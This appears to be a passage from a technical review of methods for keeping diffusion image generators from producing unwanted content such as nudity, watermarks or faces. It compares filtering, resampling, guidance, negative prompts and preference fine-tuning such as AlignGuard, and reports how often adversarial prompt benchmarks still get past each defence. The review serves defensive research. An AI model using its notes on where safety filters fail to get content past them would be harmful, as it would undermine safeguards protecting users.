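Rejection sampling generates an image, scores it, and tries again if the score is too low. Best-of-N generates a fixed number of images and keeps the one with the highest score. It uses a predictable amount of compute and always returns an image, even if all N are unwanted. The generator puts a face in 68.6% of its tench images, so even with a perfect reward model, best-of-four would return an image with a face 22% of the time (0.686⁴ ≈ 0.22). For church images, 11.4% of which have watermarks, the figure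 would be about 0.02%.

Real reward models make mistakes, and the filters that Yoon and colleagues tested made two kinds. The last two rows of the table follow from the rates they report.

| | Faces, cut-off 0.5 | Faces, cut-off 0.8 | Bedrooms, cut-off 0.5 | Bedrooms, cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images kept | 28.2% | 25.5% | 74.5% | 55.8% |
| Unwanted images among those kept | 32.0% | 29.8% | 4.16% | 2.30% |
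| Share of all unwanted images that pass | 13% | 11% | 25% | 10% |
| Share of all acceptable images discarded | 39% | 43% | 18% | 38% |

The face filter removed 87% of the faces at the lower cut-off, but faces were so common that the 13% it missed made up a third of the images it kept. The reward model gave most of these missed faces high scores, above 0.8. The bedroom ensemble gave lower scores to the broken images it missed, and the stricter cut-off removed more than half of those that had passed the lower one.

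### Guidance and filtering with the same reward model

Guidance with the first-round face model left faces in 17.8% of images, far fewer than either filter did. Under ideal conditions, guidance and filtering would both sample from the target distribution, and a mistake in r would affect them equally, so the advantage must come from departures from those conditions.

One difference is the guidance weight, which was 5. Weighting images by r⁵ roughly triples the likelihood of an image scoring 0.99 relative to one scoring 0.8, whereas a cut-off at 0.8 treats the two alike. Another difference is that the reward model, which Yoon and colleagues had trained on noisy images, scored each image at all 1,000 steps, while the filter scores each image only once. A finished face that the model wrongly scores as acceptable may develop from noisy images that it scores correctly. Yoon and colleagues did not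 test these explanations separately.

On bedrooms, plain ensemble guidance (4.56%) did no better than the filter. Guidance beat the filter only with backward guidance and recurrence added (1.36%). The bedroom classifier was trained on clean images, but guidance applied it to blurry estimates of the clean image, in which a bent wall might not yet be visible. The filter scored finished images instead. Guidance can also distort images, which filtering leaves unchanged.

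Filtering therefore suits defects that appear late in sampling, generators whose output is mostly acceptable, and reward models that are rarely confident when wrong. Guidance is more useful when most of the output is unwanted.

### Resampling partly denoised images

Filters and best-of-N use as much computation on bad images as on good ones. Particle methods generate several images together, score them partway through, drop the poor ones and copy the promising ones. The general technique is called sequential Monte Carlo, and each image is a particle. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) develops a version called Feynman-Kac steering.

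Each round has three operations, which *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) calls propagate, reweight and resample. For suppression, the sampler would first move every image forward with ordinary steps. It would then score each clean estimate and give the image the weight

G = r(x̂_0 now) / r(x̂_0 at the previous check)

with 1 as the denominator at the first check. Finally, it would draw a new population of the same size, with replacement, so that an image's chance in each draw is proportional to its weight. Here is one such step for four images.

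| Image | Previous score | Current score | Weight | Chance per draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 47% | 1.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 26% | 1.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 21% | 0.8 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.2 |

Image D has an 81% chance of disappearing. A and B now have the same score, but B's high score was already counted at the previous check. Over a whole run, the ratios multiply to r(x_0), so a large enough population follows the target distribution p(x) · r(x). Other weights also work if their product is the same. Copies of A start out identical, so the method needs a sampler that adds fresh noise to make them differ.

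Frequent resampling can leave every image in the population descended from the same one. *SteeringTTA* (2025) describes a common rule, which is to resample only when the effective sample size, (ΣG)²/ΣG², falls below half the population size. In the example it is 2.9, above the threshold of 2, so the sampler would keep all four images and carry their weights forward. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) restores variety after resampling by moving each copy at random in a way that preserves the target distribution at that noise level.

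Value-based selection chooses among candidates at every step. The ideal score for a noisy image is the soft value function. For the target p · r, this is log r_t(x_t), and classifier guidance uses its gradient. SVDD draws several candidates for the next noisy image and, according to Singhal and colleagues, continues only from the one with the highest estimated reward, which they note reduces variety.

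These methods usually score the clean estimate, which can be misleading early in sampling. In the one-number example from the section on gradients, an image at x_t = −0.5 is six times as likely to end up acceptable as one at −1.5, but the classifier's scores for their clean estimates differ by a factor of more than 2,000. With a very large population, later weights would correct this error, but a population of four would almost certainly lose the image at −1.5.

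Computing the particle weights doesn't require the reward's gradient, so the reward can come from any program that returns a number. In protein design, that could be a simulation of how a molecule folds. In text diffusion, the output consists of discrete words, which can't be changed by the small amounts a gradient describes. Singhal and colleagues steered a text model called MDLM towards grammatical sentences, raising its grammar-classifier score from 28.9 to 69.8 with four particles. Best-of-four scored 59.4 and best-of-eight scored 73.1. To study rare failures, they also raised the share of toxic text from 0.3% to 64.7% with eight particles. This shows that steering can control a rare property, although here it increased the property rather than suppressing it.

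The image experiments used ImageReward, a model of human preferences, as the reward for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table also gives scores on GenEval, a separate test of whether the image matches its prompt.

| Method | GenEval | ImageReward | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.44 | 0.187 | 2.4 |
| Gradient guidance | 0.45 | 0.668 | 20 |
| Best-of-four | 0.52 | 0.737 | not reported |
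| Resampling, four particles | 0.54 | 0.898 | 8.1 |
| Resampling with gradient guidance | 0.56 | 1.290 | 55 |

Resampling did better than gradient guidance in less than half the time, but its lead over best-of-four on GenEval was small. When resampling is combined with gradient guidance, the weight is also multiplied by the probability of each step under the original sampler divided by its probability under the guided one. This corrects for the effect of guidance on the sampling steps.

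These tests measured quality, and suppression is harder with a small population. If 95% of the images for an adversarial prompt are unwanted, four independent attempts will all be unwanted 81% of the time, leaving no acceptable image to select.

### Spending more computation only when a check fails

In August 2026, Sakurai and colleagues introduced Test-Time Scaling for Safety (T2S2). Like selection, it starts by checking the clean estimate, but it corrects the prompt instead of discarding the image. It uses a gradient only after a check fails.

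At each of the first ten steps, CLIP turns the clean estimate into a vector z and compares it with vectors e_k for prohibited concepts. The loss is

L = Σ max(0, cos(z, e_k) − 0.19)

This value is zero unless the similarity to some concept exceeds 0.19. When it first becomes positive, the method takes a few gradient steps on a correction to the encoded prompt, then restarts sampling from the same initial noise. The correction is the product of two small matrices, which limits how much it can change. The stronger of the two main settings allows up to five restarts with five gradient steps each.

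With that setting, the nudity rate on P4D fell from 72.8% to 5.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 44.8% to 6.1% on version 3.5. The median time for a P4D prompt ranged from 1.9 seconds with the smallest budget to 7.1 seconds with the largest. Everyday captions took 1.8 to 1.9 seconds at every budget, because they rarely failed the check.

T2S2 also removed cartoon characters. GPT-4o-mini recognised the target character in 83.5% of images without a defence and in none with the stronger setting, while recognition of other characters fell only from 84.1% to 79.8%. Suppressing several targets at once was harder. When Sakurai and colleagues added Picasso's style to a list that already contained nudity and two characters, the nudity rate on P4D rose from 24% to 34% and FID from 12.8 to 27.2. The method relies on CLIP to recognise unwanted content, and a ten-step search would miss content that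 first becomes visible after those steps.

### What the guarantees say about rare failures

Several 2026 papers prove how close a selection method comes to its target with a finite amount of computation. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, start from rejection sampling at every step. For suppression, their exact method would accept each candidate for the next noisy image with probability r_t, its estimated chance of ending up acceptable. If every candidate has a 10% chance, the method rejects nine out of ten even though they hardly differ. Their faster version compares each candidate with a learned baseline for the current position. In a test on points in a plane, where only about 0.1% of the generator's output met the reward criterion, the faster version took 5.5 times the computation of unguided sampling, and the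 exact method took 69 times. Their other tests used text.

In *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, Liang and Yu (2026) penalise the average loss over the worst outputs, for example the worst 20%. In their image tests, the worst 20% became easier to compress and slightly more attractive, but they did not test unsafe content. If the loss is 1 for an unwanted output and 0 otherwise, the average over the worst 20% is five times the unwanted share whenever that share is below 20%, so the penalty acts much like a larger weight on the ordinary average.

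Both papers bound the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the target contains 0.1% unwanted images and the bound is 2%, the output could contain up to 2.1%. A bound is useful for rare failures only if it is about as small as the failure rate.

Such a small bound is hard to reach. In Liang and Yu's result, errors in the estimated value function contribute

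e^(ξ/2) · √T · ε_v / (2α)

where T is the number of steps, ε_v is the size of the error, α is the strength of the pull towards the original generator, and ξ depends on the range of costs and the degree of caution. For costs between 0 and 1, 50 steps, α = 1 and full weight on the worst 20%, this equals about 525 · ε_v. Keeping it below 1% requires an error below 0.00002. The number of training samples grows as 1/ε_v², which is nearly 3 billion before other constants. The result also assumes exact sampling at each step, which a method with a few candidates does not achieve.

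These guarantees take the reward as given, so they do not cover unwanted images that the reward model scores highly. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) reports this failure in a method that also has formal guarantees. Its classifiers sometimes rated unsafe samples as safe with high confidence, so the safeguard stayed inactive. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method enforced constraints on the latent, but they no longer held exactly after decoding.

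Conformal calibration accounts for the classifier's mistakes. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) applies it to robot actions, but the same mathematics works for images. An operator collects n unwanted images not used in training, sorts their unsafe scores (1 − r) from lowest to highest, and picks a tolerated error δ. The cut-off is the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down, and the filter accepts only images that score below it. A new unwanted image then passes with probability at most δ. With 99 unwanted images and δ = 5%, the cut-off is the fifth-lowest score.

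Since k must be at least 1, a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 labelled unwanted images. With 30 watermarked church images, the lowest possible limit is 3.2%. The probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set may do worse. The limit also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and adversarial prompts violate this assumption.

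Even a valid limit applies to the share of unwanted images that pass the filter, not to the share of delivered images that are unwanted. If a filter for the tench images passed 5% of those with faces and 40% of the others, about 21% of the delivered images would still show a face. Retrying weakens the protection further. If every image for a prompt is unwanted and each has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 attempts will pass 64% of the time.

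### A negative prompt as an implicit classifier

The implicit classifier behind classifier-free guidance also works for a description u of the unwanted content. In terms of noise predictions, its gradient is

∇ log p(u | x_t) ≈ −[ε_θ(x_t, t, u) − ε_θ(x_t, t)] / √(1 − α_t)

Computing it takes no separate classifier and no backward pass. Moving against this gradient with strength μ changes the prediction for the user's prompt c to

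ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − μ · [ε_θ(x_t, t, u) − ε_θ(x_t, t)]

This is one common form of negative prompting, and some fine-tuning methods train the generator to make a similar correction by itself. Another form replaces the empty prompt with u, which steers towards a higher ratio p(c | x_t) / p(u | x_t).

Comparing this gradient with that of a reward model shows what a fixed strength gets wrong. A reward model would estimate r_t = 1 − p(u | x_t), and its gradient is

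∇ log r_t = −[p(u | x_t) / (1 − p(u | x_t))] · ∇ log p(u | x_t)

A negative prompt matches reward guidance with ω = 1 only if μ equals the odds that the image will be unwanted, the same ratio that Dynamic Negative Guidance uses. With μ = 1, the negative prompt is about a hundred times too strong when the probability of an unwanted image is 1% and nine times too weak when it is 90%.

### Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE

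Safe Latent Diffusion combines classifier-free guidance with a negative term for a predefined list of unsafe concepts:

ε̂ = ε_empty + λ · (ε_prompt − ε_empty) − μ_t · (ε_unsafe − ε_empty)

Here λ is the usual strength of the user's prompt, and μ_t varies during sampling. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes μ_t as proportional to the distance between the predictions for the user's prompt and for the unsafe concepts. The paper argues that this is backwards, because a large distance suggests that the image is safe. A threshold in the original method also limits where the correction applies.

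SAFREE acts on the encoded prompt. It builds a subspace from the embeddings of unsafe phrases and flags tokens in the user's prompt that lie close to it. In essence, it replaces the vector e of each flagged token with e − P·e, where P projects onto the unsafe subspace. The sampler then uses the filtered prompt in ordinary classifier-free guidance.

Both methods remain common baselines. In *Keep It CALM* (2026), for example, Sakurai and colleagues tested them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 alongside their own method. The first three columns after the method's name show NudeNet detection rates.

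| Method | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.8% | 62.0% | 48.4% | not reported | 25.93 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 80.2% | 60.7% | 56.0% | 51.13 | 25.75 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 65.7% | 36.7% | 43.8% | 52.97 | 24.25 |
| SAFREE | 54.4% | 25.3% | 28.4% | 42.80 | 25.85 |
| Prompt rewriting by GPT-4o-mini | 64.6% | 25.3% | 30.1% | 25.43 | 25.32 |
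| T2S2, stronger setting | 5.4% | 10.1% | 6.9% | 12.92 | 25.25 |

At its medium setting, Safe Latent Diffusion produced more nudity than no defence on two of the three sets. SAFREE did better but still let through more than half of the P4D prompts. SAFREE checks the prompt's wording, but an adversarial prompt can produce nudity with tokens that do not resemble unsafe phrases. Rewriting the prompt has the same weakness. *SPOT* (2026) addresses this weakness by using a language model to search for a nearby safer prompt, then a vision-language model to check the finished image.

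### Steering away from reference images

The Safe Denoiser of Kim and colleagues uses examples of unwanted images instead of words. The clean estimate from an ideal denoiser is an average over all possible finished images, so it is a mixture of the average acceptable image and the average unwanted one. Solving for the acceptable part gives

x̂_safe = x̂_0 + β · (x̂_0 − x̂_unsafe)

where β is the odds that the finished image will be unwanted, the same odds that a negative prompt would need for its strength. The formula is exact. In the one-number example at x_t = −0.5, the clean estimate is 0.37, the only unwanted value is −1, and the odds are 0.314/0.686 = 0.46. The result is 0.37 + 0.46 × 1.37 = 1.00, the correct acceptable value, which the approximate classifier gradient missed.

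In practice, the method has to estimate both x̂_unsafe and β. For the first, it takes a weighted average of N reference images x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ᴺ⁾, with weights proportional to

exp(−‖x_t − √α_t · x⁽ⁿ⁾‖² / (2(1 − α_t)))

A reference image counts more if adding noise to it could plausibly have produced x_t. Calculating β exactly would also require comparing x_t with all the safe training images, which is infeasible when there are billions. Kim and colleagues instead use only the average closeness to the reference images, multiplied by a tuned constant. When they combine the method with text-based defences, they also set β to zero below a threshold. They apply the correction only early in sampling because the blended reference images later act as noise and damage detail.

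With 515 nude images as references, they measured the share of adversarial prompts that produced nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion + Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.59 | 29.10 |
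| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.55 | 30.66 |

The largest gain was on MMA-Diffusion with Safe Latent Diffusion. The MMA-Diffusion prompts contain no explicit description of nudity, so text-based defences have little to detect, while the reference images work regardless of the wording. On its own, the Safe Denoiser reduced the MMA-Diffusion rate to 63.3%, similar to SAFREE alone. It needs neither an extra denoiser call nor a gradient, so it added only 0.02 seconds to the 3.18 seconds that Stable Diffusion 1.4 took per image, while SAFREE added about one second.

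Results were weaker for broader categories. With 3,000 reference images covering seven kinds of inappropriate content, the method reduced the average inappropriate probability from 22.3% to 18.7% without other defences, and from 15.3% to 14.4% when added to SAFREE. With SAFREE, the rate for illegal activity rose from 14.4% to 16.1%. On a generator of ImageNet classes, the method removed Chihuahuas completely, but on a generator of faces it reduced the share of women only from 64.0% to 55.6%. A set of reference images probably covers one breed of dog much better than it covers women's faces.

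Reference images also don't show which of their features is unwanted. Yoon and colleagues trained their watermark classifier on church images with and without the watermark, so it could learn the difference. The Safe Denoiser would compare whole latents with the watermarked examples, and the building would account for most of the similarity, so it would probably push the image away from those churches as much as from the watermark.

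## Retraining the generator on preference data

Guidance and selection add computation for every image, while fine-tuning adds it only once, during training. Fine-tuning still requires a signal that separates acceptable images from unwanted ones, and its main forms differ in how they use that signal to update the weights.

### Weighting the training images

One method repeats the generator's ordinary training on its own images and gives more weight to the good ones. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023) used it to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 follow prompts more closely, for example in the number and colour of objects. People looked at three images for the same prompt and marked each one good or bad, which produced about 27,000 labels. A reward model trained on these labels then scored the generated images, and fine-tuning minimised

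r(x_0, c) · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

together with the ordinary loss on the original training images, which limits overfitting to the generated ones.

With this loss, an image with r = 0.9 counts 18 times as much as one with r = 0.05. A generator trained only on its own images, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, would sample from the target distribution p(x) · r(x) / Z.

In practice, training is short, and the loss never pushes the generator away from an unwanted image. An image with r = 0 drops out of the training set, so unwanted content fades only as fast as other images replace it. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) add in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that applying the method too aggressively can reduce variety or quality.

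### Reinforcement learning over the denoising steps

Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of bad images. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision and the score of the finished image as the reward for the whole sequence. Its basic version changes the weights in the direction

E[ r(x_0, c) · Σ ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

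Here E is an average over images from the current generator, and the sum runs over the steps. Each step draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian, so the log-probability of x_{t−1} is easy to compute. If an image scores above average, the update makes the random choices that led to it more likely.

Training doesn't require the reward's gradient, so even a commercial moderation service that returns only scores could supply the reward. The basic version must generate new images after every update. Another version reuses a batch of images by multiplying each denoising step's contribution to the update by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one. It limits this ratio to prevent large changes to the generator.

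DPOK adds a penalty for moving away from the original generator, p_ref. It maximises

E[r(x_0, c)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(p_θ / p_ref) over images from the current generator. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and a larger β keeps them closer together.

Most of the newer methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several images for one prompt and compares their rewards. If r̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation, image k gets the advantage

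A_k = (r_k − r̄) / s

Rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 become advantages of about 1.15, 0.82, −0.82 and −1.15. Training makes images with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

This scaling works poorly when unwanted content is rare. If a prompt produces an unwanted image 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 contain none. With a yes/no reward, the generator learns nothing from those groups. With a graded reward, the formula magnifies small differences between acceptable images, because two images with rewards of 0.97 and 0.99 get the same advantages as two with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9.

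Lamba and colleagues describe how researchers adapted GRPO to image generation in 2025 and 2026:

- DanceGRPO made it stable on large image and video generators.
- Flow-GRPO extended it to flow-matching models. Their usual samplers add no fresh noise, so there are no random choices to make more or less likely. Flow-GRPO adds noise in a way that preserves the distribution at each noise level, and it uses fewer denoising steps during training.
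- BranchGRPO saves computation by letting several images share their early steps.
- AEGPO spends more of its computation on the prompts and steps where the denoiser's attention is most spread out.

### Backpropagating the reward through the sampler

If the reward model is differentiable, training can use its gradient directly. DRaFT and AlignProp backpropagate from the score of the finished image through the entire sampling run to the generator's weights. A classifier trained for guidance could therefore also be used for fine-tuning.

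Backpropagating the reward through a full run of 50 steps would require storing the intermediate results of 50 passes through the denoiser. AlignProp recomputes most of these results during backpropagation and trains only a low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, this means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million. DRaFT-K saves memory by backpropagating through only the last K steps, so the reward provides no direct training signal for the early steps, which determine the image's composition. ReFL avoids backpropagating through many steps by scoring the clean image predicted at a single step.

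*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares the errors of reward-gradient methods and reinforcement learning. Methods that use the reward's gradient at an estimate of the clean image have little random error but are severely biased at noisy steps, for the same reason that guidance is. Reinforcement learning avoids this bias, but its random error grows towards the end of sampling. By giving more computation to the steps that needed it, Lee and colleagues reached a GenEval score of 0.97 with about a fifth of the estimated training compute of TempFlow-GRPO, another GRPO method. GenEval measures how well images match their prompts, so this result does not show how well the redesigned method would suppress unwanted content.

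### From a preference to a training loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it for language models, and Diffusion-DPO adapted it to pairs of images.

The derivation starts from a model of how people choose. Suppose they judge an image x for the prompt c by a hidden rating R(x, c), which can be any number. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that they prefer x⁺ to x⁻ is

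P = exp(R(x⁺, c)) / [exp(R(x⁺, c)) + exp(R(x⁻, c))] = S(R(x⁺, c) − R(x⁻, c))

where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal ratings give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

The next step connects the rating to the generator. If fine-tuning maximises the average of R with the same KL penalty as DPOK, the best possible distribution is

p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp(R(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

Solving this for the rating gives

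R(x, c) = β · log[p*(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)] + β · log Z(c)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is high for images that the fine-tuned generator makes more often than the original does. The constant Z(c) is too hard to compute, but it is the same for both images and cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other. DPO therefore puts the current generator p_θ in place of p* and minimises

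−log S(β · log[p_θ(x⁺ | c) / p_ref(x⁺ | c)] − β · log[p_θ(x⁻ | c) / p_ref(x⁻ | c)])

For example, if β = 1 and retraining makes the generator twice as likely to produce the preferred image and half as likely to produce the rejected one, the predicted probability of the preference is 80%.

A language model can compute the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its words, but a diffusion model can't compute the probability of an image, p_θ(x | c), this way, because countless sequences of noisy images can end in the same image and their probabilities must all be added up. Diffusion-DPO instead uses the probability of a whole sequence, which is a product of Gaussians. But *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the resulting loss is still intractable, because it requires sampling sequences from the generator being trained.

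Diffusion-DPO makes the noisy images by adding noise to the two finished images, as in ordinary training. It also moves the average over steps outside the function −log S, so training can use one random step at a time. Because −log S is convex, the resulting loss is an upper bound on the original.

For Gaussian steps, comparing log-probabilities amounts to comparing squared errors in the predicted noise. Let e_θ⁺ be the current generator's error ‖ε⁺ − ε_θ(x_t⁺, t, c)‖² on the preferred image and e_ref⁺ the error of the frozen original, with e_θ⁻ and e_ref⁻ for the rejected image. *Linear-DPO* (2026) describes the result as an approximate objective based on the standard denoising loss:

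Δ = (e_θ⁺ − e_ref⁺) − (e_θ⁻ − e_ref⁻)

L = −log S(−β · T · w_t · Δ)

T is the number of steps, and w_t is a weight that depends on the noise level.

Lowering e_θ⁺ makes the generator better at recovering the preferred image from noise, and therefore more likely to produce it, while raising e_θ⁻ makes it worse at recovering the rejected image. The two reference errors stay fixed during training, but they determine each pair's weight. At the start, Δ is zero and every pair has the same weight. Once the generator clearly separates a pair, S shrinks that pair's contribution towards zero.

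Lamba and colleagues describe Diffusion-KTO, which learns from likes and dislikes of individual images instead of pairs. It could therefore use the kind of labels that Yoon and colleagues collected by clicking on unwanted images.

### Why a lower loss can mean a worse generator

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error. This table shows the loss for four hypothetical generators when β · T · w_t = 20.

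| Generator | Change in preferred error | Change in rejected error | Δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Better on both images | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Better on the preferred image, worse on the rejected one | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.05 | 0.31 |
| Worse on both images | +0.05 | +0.20 | −0.15 | 0.05 |

The last generator has the lowest loss even though it has become worse at denoising the preferred image. The error on the preferred image cannot fall below zero, but the error on the rejected image can grow without limit, and the loss does not specify what the generator should produce in place of the rejected image.

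In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO and found that the denoising errors on both preferred and rejected images tended to rise. The gap between the two errors widened as intended, but the generated images got worse.

Their remedy reduces the influence of the rejected image whenever it would harm the preferred one. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two errors. A training step moves along −g⁺ + λ · g⁻, where λ is normally 1. To a first approximation, the preferred error does not rise if

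λ ≤ ‖g⁺‖² / (g⁺ · g⁻)

This limit applies only when g⁺ · g⁻ is positive. Otherwise, raising the rejected error does not raise the preferred one.

Suppose the preferred error has gradient g⁺ = (1, 0), the rejected error has gradient g⁻ = (2, 1), and the update step is −g⁺ + λg⁻. With λ = 1, the step is (1, 1), which increases the preferred error. At λ = 0.5 the preferred error stays the same, and any smaller λ reduces it. With λ = 0.45, the step is (−0.1, 0.45), so the preferred error falls while the rejected error still rises.

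Computing these gradients for all the weights would take too much memory, so Fu and colleagues use gradients with respect to the predicted noise and multiply the limit by a safety factor, 1 − μ. The guarantee is therefore only approximate for the weights. The method improved automatic scores for human preference, attractiveness and prompt match on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Ovis-U1. These tests measured general quality, but safety training uses the same loss and could fail in the same way.

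### AlignGuard

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first released as SafetyDPO, applied this kind of training to unsafe content in general. It started from 723 harmful concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity.

For each concept, a language model wrote short prompts for unsafe images, then rewrote each prompt to remove the harmful content while changing as little else as possible. The generator to be fine-tuned made an image from each version. This produced 23,690 pairs of prompts with their images, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing.

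Liu and colleagues assumed, without having anyone label the images, that the image from the rewritten prompt was always the better one. However, they measured an inappropriate probability of only 0.43 for the unsafe prompts in the dataset. Unless the classifiers missed many unsafe images, many of the rejected images contained nothing visibly unsafe, and those pairs trained the generator to avoid harmless differences.

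Training uses each pair twice. Let x_S and x_U be the safe and unsafe images, and c_S and c_U their prompts. The total loss is

L_DPO(x_S preferred to x_U, given c_U) + L_DPO(x_S preferred to x_U, given c_S)

The first term trains the generator to produce the safe image when given an unsafe prompt. On its own, this term could also train the generator to ignore prompts, because the safe image does not match the unsafe prompt. The second term counters this by using a prompt that the safe image does match.

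A single adapter has to learn many distinctions that depend on context, such as the difference between a harmless knife in a kitchen and a knife in a scene of harassment. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a separate LoRA of rank 4 for each of seven categories and combined them with a procedure they call Co-Merge.

Co-Merge runs 100 unsafe prompts through the generator with each LoRA in turn. At each neuron position, it counts the prompts on which each LoRA has the strongest activation, then copies the neuron from the LoRA with the highest count. If the counts are 45 for the violence LoRA, 30 for the hate LoRA and 25 for the sexual-content LoRA, the merged LoRA gets the violence LoRA's neuron at that position. The merged LoRA is the same size as a single LoRA, so merging adds no computation during sampling.

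On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the full method lowered the inappropriate probability on the test prompts from 0.51 to 0.07. On 8,000 prompts about 200 concepts that were not in the training data, it lowered the probability from 0.41 to 0.06. The same language-model procedure presumably wrote these prompts, so they test new subjects more than new ways of asking.

### Which parts of AlignGuard matter

Liu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. FID and CLIP score in this table come from everyday COCO captions.

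| Version | Inappropriate probability | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Full method | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| Black image as the preferred image | 0.21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Unsafe image with a warning sign as the preferred image | 0.16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| No loss term for safe prompts | 0.16 | 74.82 | 30.78 |
| LoRAs combined by averaging (Model Soups) | 0.14 | 69.83 | 33.40 |
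| LoRAs combined with TIES | 0.09 | 79.79 | 28.85 |
| LoRAs of rank 16 | 0.03 | 77.67 | 30.99 |

A paired safe image worked better than a black one on all three measures, probably because it shares most of its content with the unsafe image. The two halves of the DPO loss then largely cancel on the shared parts, and training concentrates on what differs. A black image differs from the unsafe one everywhere, so the generator also learns to avoid the ordinary parts of the scene. With a warning sign, much of the unsafe image remains visible in the preferred one, which may explain why suppression was weaker.

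The loss term for safe prompts also improved all three measures. It was meant to protect ordinary images, but it more than halved the inappropriate probability too, probably because it adds a second training signal against the unsafe image.

The remaining choices mostly trade suppression against quality. Rank 16 suppressed more than rank 4 but damaged everyday images, while simple averaging suppressed less and left them almost unchanged. The number of prompts used for merging also affected this trade-off. Merging with 10 prompts instead of 100 gave an inappropriate probability of 0.08 and a CLIP score of 33.35, which many operators would consider the better result.

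Liu and colleagues report an average inappropriate probability of 0.16 for one LoRA trained on all seven categories together. This is inconsistent with their results by category, which range from 0.16 to 0.22 and average about 0.20. The merged LoRA was clearly better whichever figure is used.

It is less clear that specialisation is the reason. The hate LoRA suppressed sexual content better than the sexual-content LoRA did (0.11 compared with 0.16), so the individual LoRAs were not very specialised. The merged LoRA also had a lower rate than every individual LoRA in every category, so merging did more than preserve what each had learned. Since Co-Merge selects the most active neurons, it may simply change the generator more strongly.

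FID and CLIP score may also miss some of the damage. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested safety methods that fine-tune the text encoder, the network that encodes the prompt. It evaluated them with TIFA, a score based on questions about the objects, colours, counts and relationships that a prompt specifies. One method, DES, improved FID from 17.23 to 16.23 and lowered the CLIP score by only one point. But its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, with the largest loss on prompts about food.

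The encoded prompts had moved closer together, and the categories whose prompts became more crowded lost more accuracy. Adding loss terms that preserved the spread of the encoded prompts and the similarities between related ones raised the TIFA score to 75.4. AlignGuard steers the generator's image representation instead of retraining the text encoder, so it may not have this problem. However, its published tests measure prompt match only with the CLIP score, so they do not rule out a similar loss of detail.

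### Does more preference data help?

Liu and colleagues conclude that AlignGuard benefits from large datasets. Their measurements support this less clearly.

| Share of the training data | Training pairs | Inappropriate probability | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,570 | 0.10 | 72.87 | 27.30 |
| 25% | about 3,920 | 0.16 | 71.91 | 27.34 |
| 50% | about 7,850 | 0.17 | 72.76 | 27.20 |
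| 100% | 15,690 | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

Suppression got worse as the number of pairs increased from 10% to 50% of the data. With 8,000 test prompts, the difference between 0.10 and 0.16 is far too large to be chance variation in the test. It could be variation between training runs, since the paper gives only one result for each amount of data.

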